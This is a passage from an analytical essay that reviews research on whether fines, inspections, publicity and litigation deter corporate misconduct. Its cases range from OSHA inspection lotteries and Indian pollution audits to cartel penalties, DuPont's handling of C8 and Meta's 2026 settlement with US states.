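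The same team's published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the gap may arise because within three years OSHA had also inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery, so a simple comparison understates the effect. The team's working paper tried to correct for this. But the researchers had committed to the simpler analysis in advance, so its estimate of 3–4% deserves more weight than a later, more favourable one usually would.

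It is also unclear how much of the effect is deterrence. Levine estimated that an average Californian inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Firms had good reason to remove such expensive hazards before an inspector came, so some probably hadn't noticed them. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw can prevent an injury without deterring anyone. But if the mere possibility of a visit makes every firm in California more careful, including those in the comparison group, the difference between the groups understates what inspections achieve.

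### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

On paper, the Indian state of Gujarat has severe penalties for pollution. The regulator can close a plant for breaking its limits, and can cut off the water and electricity of one that fails to submit its yearly environmental audit. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would cost, so some auditors presumably never took the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent ones. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it.

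The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditor and paid a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Under this system, auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many of them were also auditing plants under the old system, and they reported less truthfully on those, so the improvement must have come from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

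The plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The reform raised the expected penalty by making punishment more likely, without changing the law or the size of the fines. The experiment can't show which of the reform's four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received all four.

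Increasing the number of inspections had a much smaller effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double inspections at randomly chosen plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had planned themselves. Officials normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

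Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection targeted by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. The exact ratio depends on the model, but the OSHA research also supports targeting. Johnson and colleagues calculate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Random inspections are the easiest to evaluate and probably the least effective, so the trials may underestimate what a good inspectorate can do. However, targeting gives officials discretion, which they can also use to spare well-connected offenders.

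### Fines and publicity that reach other firms

Much of a penalty's value comes from its effect on firms that weren't penalized. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from what they call the regulator's reputation, as other mills saw the fine and concluded that the regulator was willing to punish them too. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

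An effect this large could justify a case that costs the enforcer more than it gains, like the one in the earlier two-stage example. But regulators didn't assign these fines at random. A new governor who cared about rivers, for example, might have caused both the fines and some of the improvement.

Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to more workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties passed a cutoff of around $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise similar, so Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the inspection studies, compared other workplaces near each group in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). Those near a workplace named in a press release complied better and had fewer injuries. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

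Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their own workers would react. The result may apply less to very large companies, because a multinational that is in the news every week may barely notice another bad story, even though a local employer has reason to fear one in the local paper.

Regulators can also make each penalty depend on the firm's record. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency designates serious repeat offenders as high-priority violators, which face much higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses enforcement records to estimate a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. It estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped escalating and kept fines constant.

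Escalation makes a first violation cost a plant more than the fine, because it also brings the plant closer to the list. It lets the agency save its heaviest fines for plants that haven't responded to lighter ones. The 164% is a model's prediction about a policy that nobody tried, so it is weaker evidence than a result from a lottery. It also doesn't show that the penalties are high enough, and other researchers estimate that large violations of the same Act can still be profitable.

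### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known experiment on fines seems to contradict all this. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six began charging parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they could buy.

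The study is a poor guide to how companies respond to fines, though people often cite it to argue that companies treat them as a cost of doing business. The fine was too small, under the economic model, to deter anyone who valued the time, and it removed the guilt parents felt towards a teacher they saw every day. A company that already compares the cost of a filter with the cost of a fine has less guilt to lose. Unlike the parents, the paper mills complied more after a fine. The comparison fits better where a penalty is small and doesn't grow with repetition, because a company can then budget for it.

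### Banks and company-formation agents

Rules against money laundering have let researchers test much larger organisations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, requires banks and the agents who create companies for customers to find out who really owns the companies they deal with. This check matters most for shell companies, which do no real business and can hide the person who controls the money.

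For *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), Allred, Findley and colleagues posed as consultants and emailed 1,639 agents in 176 countries, asking them to set up a company confidentially. Some of the emails, chosen at random, mentioned that breaking the international rules could lead to legal penalties. Agents counted as fully compliant only if they asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document. The table shows the percentage of agents who gave each type of response.

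| Response | All agents, penalties not mentioned | All agents, penalties mentioned | Tax havens, penalties not mentioned | Tax havens, penalties mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified photo ID | 19.5 | 16.4 | 39.8 | 23.6 |
| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 16.7 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Refused | 10.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Did not reply | 44.8 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 45.3 |

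Mentioning penalties didn't improve compliance. Outright refusals fell significantly across the whole sample, and full compliance fell by 16 percentage points in tax havens. Some of the fall in tax havens may be harmless, since more agents there didn't reply to the suspicious email and so didn't sell an anonymous company.

The warning also came from the customer, and a customer who mentions penalties while asking for secrecy may look like an undercover investigator. The warning didn't change the agent's actual chance of being punished, so the experiment tested only the effect of a reminder. We can't infer from it what a real increase in fines would do.

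The differences between countries bear more directly on power, because compliance was higher where the government was weaker relative to those putting pressure on it. Among the agents who replied, 35.5% of those in tax havens fell short of full compliance, compared with 51.2% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Allred and colleagues had predicted this, because tax havens have little power and depend heavily on selling companies to foreigners, so an FATF blacklist would hurt them badly. But the researchers couldn't assign agents to countries at random, and agents in tax havens may just be better at paperwork because they deal with foreign customers all the time.

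In the experiment with banks, the researchers actually registered a dozen shell companies and asked every bank with international connections, about 5,000 in all, to open accounts for them. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), some of the companies came from places associated with corruption or terrorism, such as Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and others from Australia and New Zealand. The emails to the banks gave annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Under the rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely.

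*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024) concludes that the rules "don't work", because banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between risky and safe customers. The summary that accompanies the data is milder, describing banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. Banks responded most clearly to signs of terrorist financing, which made them more likely to refuse or not to answer. Larger revenues made no difference.

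The banks' indifference to revenue does not fit the economic model. A calculating bank would take more trouble over a customer worth $30 million than over one worth $500,000, whatever it thought of the fines. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines instead. Some of these banks are among the largest companies in the world, so this is the closest the field experiments come to testing powerful corporations. But a fairly junior employee probably answers emails about new accounts, and the reply is weak evidence of how the bank's directors weigh a fine. A fine can still lose its effect inside the bank, because the directors may fear it while the employee answering the email may never have thought about it.

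Stricter rules haven't obviously helped. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares approaches made to company-formation agents in 2010–11 with a second round in 2020–21. Between the two rounds, many countries tightened their laws, and some banks paid fines of billions of dollars for failing to stop dirty money. The preliminary results show that the agents did no better in the second round and possibly did worse. The FATF's president at the time complained that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach", filling in the forms without looking at the real risks.

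### Asking managers directly

Researchers cannot ethically give managers real opportunities to fix prices, so some use hypothetical ones. Paternoster and Simpson (1996), in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, gave business students and executives short stories about a manager who could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break pollution limits. The stories varied in details such as the risk of being caught, and respondents said how likely they would be to commit the offence in the manager's place. The threat of punishment mattered to respondents with weaker moral objections, but those who thought the act seriously wrong gave almost no weight to what they might gain or lose.

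This suggests that penalties influence only a minority of managers, who are also the ones most likely to offend. Because the details were varied at random, researchers can tell which ones changed people's answers, but people face no consequences for what they say on a questionnaire. Someone under pressure to meet a profit target may act quite differently.

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) asked the managers of 410 Australian nursing homes about the risks of breaking the rules and compared their answers with how well the homes complied. They found little support for the idea that homes comply better when their managers expect punishment to be more likely or more severe.

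### Pooling the studies

When results are this mixed, a natural step is to average them. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) summarises 106 studies published before 2012, which measure outcomes ranging from oil spills to managers' stated intentions. It was written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy.

To average such different outcomes, the reviewers first had to convert them to a common scale. Where a study compared two groups, they used the standardised mean difference,

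d = (offending without enforcement − offending with enforcement) / standard deviation,

so a positive number means deterrence. Where a study measured enforcement by degrees, such as the number of inspections, they used a correlation instead. They then averaged the results of similar studies and gave more weight to the precise ones. Each study's weight was

w = 1 / (v + τ²),

where v is the study's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one study to another.

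Suppose one small study finds an effect of 0.4 with a variance of 0.04, and a larger one finds 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the variance between studies (τ²) is zero, the larger study gets four times the weight and the average is 0.16. If τ² is 0.05, the larger study gets only 1.5 times the weight and the average rises to 0.22. The reviewers separated studies of companies, individuals and geographic areas, and separated studies of a single moment from those that followed their subjects over time.

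The main results for companies, all from studies of a single moment, were as follows.

| Type of enforcement | Measure | Results pooled | Average effect | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or stricter laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.02 | No |
| Punishment | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
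| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Several types combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

The reviewers calculated 25 averages for companies, individuals and areas. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25. The review's summary states that no company-level result for regulatory policy was significant, but the detailed results include one, the 0.87 in the table.

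The two rows for regulatory policy contradict each other. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke some companies into defiance. Levine's point about inspectors is a simpler explanation. Inspectors visit bad workplaces more often, so the number of visits rises with the number of violations even if every visit helps. Averaging eighteen studies that share this bias doesn't remove it, so a small effect in the review is weak evidence that enforcement fails.

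Other biases run in the opposite direction. Studies without statistical controls tended to find more deterrence than studies with them. Experiments found less deterrence than other studies in the two categories where the reviewers could compare designs. Self-reports also showed more deterrence than official records. This fits the contrast between the results of Paternoster and Simpson's questionnaires and those from the nursing homes, though official records miss undiscovered offences.

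In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single type of enforcement that significantly deterred companies, and it didn't do so in every kind of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent and significant effect on both companies and individuals. The reviewers recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation, and expect a mixture of measures to work best. The evaluation organisation 3ie rates its confidence in the review as "low", its lowest grade.

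The 2014 review classed a study as a combined treatment when it merged several measures and the reviewers couldn't separate them. One example is a score that adds a manager's estimate of the chance of prosecution to an estimate of the chance of inspection. Such a study doesn't compare an agency that mixes its methods with one that doesn't, so it's easy to read too much into the result for this category. A combined score can also correlate better with offending because it measures the general fear of enforcement more accurately than a single question does. A correlation of 0.11 is also small, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies.

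Neither review shows whether the effects depend on a company's size. Simpson and colleagues had planned to test whether they varied with profits and number of employees, but too few studies reported those figures. The trials have much the same gap, since the firms in the Californian study had 34 employees on average and each operated at a single site. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a state can change the behaviour of plants and ordinary firms much weaker than itself, but they don't establish that it can do the same to a company with the resources to fight back.

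### The case for escalating enforcement

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued for mixed enforcement long before these reviews. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), he and Ian Ayres proposed that regulators work up a pyramid of measures. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion, which should settle most cases. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence.

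One argument for starting gently is that persuasion is cheap, which leaves more money for the hard cases. Another is that some managers want to obey the law and others obey only when it pays, and the same manager may do both on different days. A regulator that begins with a heavy fine may antagonise the first kind, while one that only ever persuades invites the second kind to ignore it. A regulator that escalates in steps doesn't have to guess which kind it faces, because the firm's response to each step reveals it.

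*In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite's (2016) response to the 2016 review, calls the review's conclusions credible "within the considerable limitations" of the data. He thinks they become more persuasive alongside studies the reviewers left out, including those that link inspections to fewer injuries. In his view, safety law exists to keep workers alive, so researchers should care more about deaths and injuries than about counts of corporate crimes. He accepts that the review leaves open which mixture of punishment and persuasion works best.

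The Clean Air Act study supports the escalating part of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, since it finds that rising penalties do much more than constant ones. The Shimshack and Ward result fits the pyramid less well, because the mills responded to fines but not to milder sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that mild measures work only when the firm knows harsher ones could follow. The pyramid therefore depends on a credible threat of the harshest penalty. A regulator can plausibly threaten to close a nursing home, because the residents can move to another. A threat to close a country's largest bank is much harder to believe, and if the bank doesn't believe it, the bank has less reason to heed a warning.

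## Penalty records, share prices and internal documents of large companies

A dozen global banks are too few for an agency to run a useful randomised experiment, so researchers study the largest companies through penalty records, share prices and the internal documents that lawsuits occasionally reveal. Many critics conclude from these sources that big companies absorb fines as a cost of doing business. That claim depends on how the fine compares with the profit from the offence, and a fine that is tiny relative to a company's revenue can still exceed that profit.

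### Repeat offenders and the size of their fines

Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021) compares fines with company size in US federal prosecutions of listed companies between 2001 and 2018. After merging cases about the same conduct, Lund and Sarin had 272 parent companies, 51 of which had been prosecuted more than once. These repeat offenders were much larger than the one-time offenders. They paid more on average, $256 million compared with $122 million, but far less in proportion to their size.

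| Penalty as a share of | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

The low percentages are based on total penalties, which include restitution, forfeited profits and payments to enforcers in parallel civil suits as well as criminal fines. Prosecutors did not get tougher as a company's record grew. Later fines were larger in dollars than first fines but smaller as a share of assets or revenue.

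Lund and Sarin suspect that prosecutors have an upper limit in mind for fines. A fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets, about the average share for a one-time offender, would have been $81 billion, which may be politically impossible. Statutes also cap many fines, and a prosecutor can win national attention with a much smaller one. Wells Fargo's $1 billion settlement, which commentators praised as aggressive, was 0.1% of the bank's assets.

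The percentages are less informative than they look. The average gives a failing company with a crushing fine as much weight as Volkswagen, so a few failing companies could account for much of the gap. Assets are also a poor measure for banks, which hold other people's money, and many of the repeat offenders were banks. More importantly, a larger company doesn't necessarily gain more from an offence. If one subsidiary of a huge company pays a bribe to win a $5 million contract, the other subsidiaries' revenue shouldn't affect its fine. Lund and Sarin reply that large companies usually do more harm when they offend, because they have more customers to cheat, but concede that they can't rule out that the smaller companies committed worse crimes.

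Large companies also have more chances to offend. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees can expect 0.1 prosecutions over 18 years, and one with 100,000 employees can expect one. The two are equally law-abiding per employee. If offences occur at random, about 5% of the smaller companies that face one prosecution will face another, compared with 42% of the larger ones. A list of repeat offenders would therefore consist mostly of very large companies even if fines deterred companies of every size equally well.

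The same problem affects *Sanctioning corporate crime* (Burns, Lynch and Smith, 2024), which found that the 50 US companies with the highest revenues averaged about 12 violations a year between 2016 and 2020, and that all of them were repeat offenders within those five years. This shows that fines didn't stop violations. But some of these companies employ hundreds of thousands of people, so without a rate per employee or per site we can't tell whether they obey the law less than smaller firms.

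Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offenders accounted for a growing share of the crimes in their data, rising from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some of this rise is automatic, because the records begin in 2001 and a company that faced charges in 2015 had more years in which it could have had an earlier case. But that can't easily explain the jump between 2010 and 2011. A change in targets might explain it, since prosecutors turned to the global banks after the financial crisis, and some of these banks had been involved in several scandals. UBS settled cases in five different years between 2009 and 2015.

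Lund and Sarin's 2020 draft, *The Cost of Doing Business*, opens with PG&E, whose power lines started the 2018 wildfire. A jury had already convicted the company in 2016, after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. The court imposed the maximum fine, a trivial $3 million, less than two years before the wildfire. PG&E's estimated liabilities for the wildfire were about $30 billion and drove it into bankruptcy. If the prospect of such losses didn't make PG&E maintain its lines properly, a larger criminal fine might not have either.

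### Why complaints can rise without more crime

Lund and Sarin use three kinds of report in place of the missing crime statistics. Banks must file suspicious activity reports when they suspect financial crime, and the number of these reports naming a bank's own insiders rose steeply between 2012 and 2019. Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose between 2014 and 2019 for every type of product except mortgages. Whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

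Consumer complaints, whistleblower tips and banks' reports of suspicious activity could all have risen without any increase in crime. The CFPB opened only in 2011, so consumers were still discovering it. The SEC's whistleblower programme began the same year and pays informants 10% to 30% of what it recovers in large cases. News of multimillion-dollar rewards brings in more tips. Banks under closer scrutiny after the financial crisis may have reported suspicions they would once have ignored.

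Lund and Sarin acknowledge these possibilities but doubt that they explain everything. If consumers had become more willing to complain, they argue, mortgage complaints would have risen too. That reply is weak because fewer borrowers were falling behind on their mortgages, which could have kept complaints down. Two of their examples also suggest that publicity drives complaints. Credit-card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in late 2016, but its staff had been opening fake accounts for years before the scandal made national news that September. Complaints about student loans rose sharply in early 2017, just as the CFPB sued the lender Navient over its past conduct.

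The three trends are therefore poor evidence that crime increased. Even a real increase wouldn't show that fines had failed, because prosecutions became rarer over the same period.

### The misconduct that nobody finds

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave economists a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the books carefully. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales assumed that these clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds. In that case,

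chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one-third of corporate frauds are detected. They then estimated that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The true chance of detection is below a third if the new auditors missed some frauds. It is higher if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, but Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) that Andersen's large clients corrected their accounts about as often as its rivals' large clients did. The estimate covers only fraud against investors, who employ auditors and analysts to look for it. No comparable estimate exists for companies that pollute rivers or bribe foreign ministers, and those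 offences may be harder to detect.

Nathan Atkinson estimated in *Profiting from Pollution* that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act remain profitable even after the company is caught and fined. (His work with Admati and Pfleiderer on managers' pay assumes that fines are often too low.) Yet the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) penalty policy has called since 1984 for fines that at least remove what a company gained by not complying. Even a fine that exactly removed that gain would deter only if violators were certain to be caught.

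Atkinson's estimate bears more directly on the cost-of-business claim than Lund and Sarin's percentages do, because it compares fines with gains. However, it depends on what compliance would have cost, which the companies know better than any researcher. The estimate is also compatible with the finding that fines made American paper mills pollute less, since a fine can make most mills more careful and still be too small to deter the one with the most to gain from polluting.

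### Whether price-fixing pays

Economists can make a fuller calculation for cartels, because they can estimate how far a cartel raised prices and compare the overcharge with what its members paid. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande counted fines, damages and prison terms, and concluded that US penalties were only 9% to 21% of the level needed to deter cartels properly. They proposed making penalties five times as large.

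Other economists think the typical cartel overcharge is smaller than the 31% to 49% average in Connor and Lande's survey of past estimates. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni argued in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (2015) that the surveyed estimates were unreliable and that a few extreme ones distorted the average. After correcting for this, they estimated the typical overcharge at about 16%.

Defenders of the American system also point to private damages, which US law triples. In principle, a cartel that overcharged customers by $100 million owes them $300 million. But most cases settle, and Connor and Lande examined 71 settlements in *Not Treble Damages* (2015). The median settlement returned 37% of the overcharge. The mean was 66% when every cartel counted equally but 19% when weighted by sales, so customers of larger cartels tended to recover a smaller share. This is some of the clearest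 evidence that penalties weaken as offenders get larger, though it doesn't show whether the reason is better lawyers, weaker claims or judges' and plaintiffs' reluctance to risk an enormous verdict.

The chance of detection is even harder to establish. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in *Price Fixing* (1991) that US authorities caught at most 13% to 17% of cartels in any one year. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts six years has a 62% chance of getting caught. But Bryant and Eckard could study only cartels that the authorities eventually found, so the true annual rate is probably lower.

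The rough calculation in the table shows how much these numbers matter. US sentencing guidelines start a company's fine at 20% of the sales the cartel affected. The table adds typical damages of 37% of the overcharge to that fine and compares the total with the penalty that would remove the gain from price-fixing. All figures except the chance of detection are percentages of affected sales.

| Overcharge | Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Fine plus typical damages |
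|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 80 | 27 |
| 16 | 25% | 64 | 26 |
| 16 | 40% | 40 | 26 |
| 16 | 62% | 26 | 26 |

The cartel breaks even only in the last row, which uses the most optimistic estimate of detection. In the others it makes a profit, though the shortfall in penalties is smaller than Connor and Lande's 9% to 21% implies. The calculation ignores the value of receiving the gain years before paying the penalty. It also leaves out prison, which US antitrust officials consider their best deterrent. Three of them, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, reported in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that they hadn't found any company returning to price-fixing after a US conviction since 1999. If that is right, cartels are quite unlike the offences in Lund and Sarin's data. However, the officials' records would also miss a company that had learned to hide its cartels better.

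### Rewarding the first cartel member to confess

Leniency programmes are the main reason to think that detection has improved. The first cartel member to confess escapes its fine, and its evidence helps convict the others. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. In the model by Admati and colleagues, discounts for self-reporting sometimes made misconduct more attractive because any company could plan to confess later. That plan is riskier in a cartel, where only one member can count on full immunity.

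The United States made its leniency programme much more generous in 1993. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) separates the programme's effect on detection from its effect on deterrence, using only the cartels that the authorities caught. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as the programme begins. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to find. US cases followed this pattern. Miller's model implies that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%. A 62% increase would raise a 25% chance of detection to about 40%, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

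The European evidence is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that the EU's first programme, from 1996, made investigations faster but didn't clearly make cartels less stable. In *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (2019), Ailin Dong, Massimo Massa and Alminas Žaldokas used company accounts from many countries, so their results didn't depend on cartels being discovered. They found that profit margins fell after countries adopted leniency laws, as expected if companies had stopped fixing prices. But mergers increased, which suggests that some companies found a legal way to stop competing.

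### Losses on the stock market

A fine is often only a small part of what a company loses when people learn of its misconduct. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's market value, shareholders lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 36 cents of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and $2.71, about seven and a half times as much, to lost reputation. Lenders charge more to a company that has lied to them, and customers and suppliers ask for better terms.

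The reputational loss is the fall in the share price minus the other losses, so it includes anything else investors learned at the same time, such as that the business was in trouble. This matters in fraud cases because managers often falsify accounts to hide bad results. Even if half of the $2.71 had nothing to do with reputation, the rest would still be almost four times the legal penalty. Anyone who compares only the fine with the gain will badly underestimate what accounting fraud costs a company.

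Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Share prices fell after these too, but only by about as much as the companies had to pay in legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same split among British financial firms, whose reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine when they had wronged customers or investors and zero when the victims were outsiders.

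Customers may leave a bank that cheats them, but someone who buys a frying pan gets the same pan whether or not the factory poisoned a river. The law therefore has to provide nearly all the deterrence against harm to outsiders, who are often the people least able to find out who harmed them.

Lund and Sarin note that a company's shares usually recover quickly after charges and tend to rise when the enforcer announces the fine. Share prices move when news differs from what investors expected, so such a rise doesn't prove, as critics sometimes claim, that the fine did the company no harm. If investors expect a company to pay $20 billion and it settles for $12 billion, its shares should go up, even though the company is $12 billion poorer than if it had never faced the claim.

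### DuPont's decision to keep using C8

Penalty records and share prices rarely show what managers expected when they broke a rule or caused harm. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales had better evidence of this for *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), because lawsuits had forced the chemical company DuPont to hand over decades of internal documents. The documents concerned C8, also called PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 barely breaks down in the environment and builds up in human blood.

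By 1984 DuPont had found C8 in tap water near the plant and had reason to suspect it was harmful. Managers met that May to discuss ways of reducing emissions. According to a memo of the meeting, they found the options unattractive for that line of business and expected the company's legal and medical staff to favour eliminating the chemical. They also noted that DuPont was already liable for 32 years of past emissions, so they counted only the extra liability from continuing. DuPont went on using C8, and its emissions grew until about 2000.

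DuPont's payments over C8 came late. A farmer whose cattle were dying sued in 1999, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, found the first incriminating papers. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, less than 0.1% of its sales that year, to settle with the EPA for withholding what it knew about C8. It had also settled with local residents for more than $100 million. Part of that money funded a health study, which linked C8 to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Residents could then sue over their illnesses, and in 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. Shapira and Zingales estimate DuPont's total cost at around $1 billion.

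For the managers deciding in 1984, that cost was decades away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $671 million due in 33 years was worth about $29 million in 1984. If the managers had put the chance of ever paying it at one in four, the expected cost would have been about $7 million. These figures are illustrative, but Shapira and Zingales reach the same conclusion from the documents. They reject ignorance, bad luck and poor governance as explanations, and argue that polluting was the profitable choice for DuPont at any reasonable estimate of the odds, although it did society far more harm than it saved the company.

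"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" traces the failure of regulation, lawsuits and reputation largely to DuPont's control of the information. Regulators and residents couldn't act on test results they had never seen. A larger fine would have had limited effect because DuPont was so unlikely to have to pay it, and any payment would have come so much later.

This is a single case, and we know about it only because the company was eventually caught. The 1984 memo also doesn't contain a full calculation of odds and costs, so Shapira and Zingales had to reconstruct one. Still, the case is unusually direct evidence that managers at a respected company weighed future liability against the cost of cleaner production and chose to risk the liability. They may have underestimated it, since in 2023 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay another $1.185 billion to American water suppliers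 over C8 and similar chemicals.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They accused it of designing features that hook children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Four of the states went to trial in August 2026. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with 51 states and territories without admitting liability.

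Published totals for Meta's settlement with states range from $17 billion to $18 billion. The higher figure, Meta's own, apparently includes money for Texas, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) totals the payments in the settlement itself at $12.19 billion guaranteed over ten years, plus up to $5.02 billion if Meta's rivals accept similar terms. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

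| | Ten-year total | Average per year | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments | $12.19 billion | $1.22 billion | 0.61% |
| With the conditional payments | $17.21 billion | $1.72 billion | 0.86% |

These shares will shrink if Meta keeps growing. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Meta takes in the average annual guaranteed payment in less than two days.

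The settlement looks more severe in the accounts for that quarter, because Meta recorded $9.89 billion of the cost at once. That is about the present value of the guaranteed payments at a 6% interest rate. The charge cut operating income from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin had halved to 20% in a year, but the settlement accounts for slightly less than half of the increase in its costs.

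The four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The guaranteed payments to all 51 come to 6% of that sum, and the maximum to 9%. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such a verdict was unlikely or even impossible. The maximum payment is about 1% of that figure. Neither figure measures what Meta gained from the conduct, and no public estimate separates its profit from the disputed features, so we can't say whether the settlement exceeds that profit.

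The settlement also requires changes to the products, which may cost Meta more than the payments. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and PPC Land describe the main ones for users under 18:

- a two-hour daily limit across Meta's apps and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can relax
- no notifications during school hours or between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., with some exceptions
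- prompts to take a break after 60 and 90 minutes
- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
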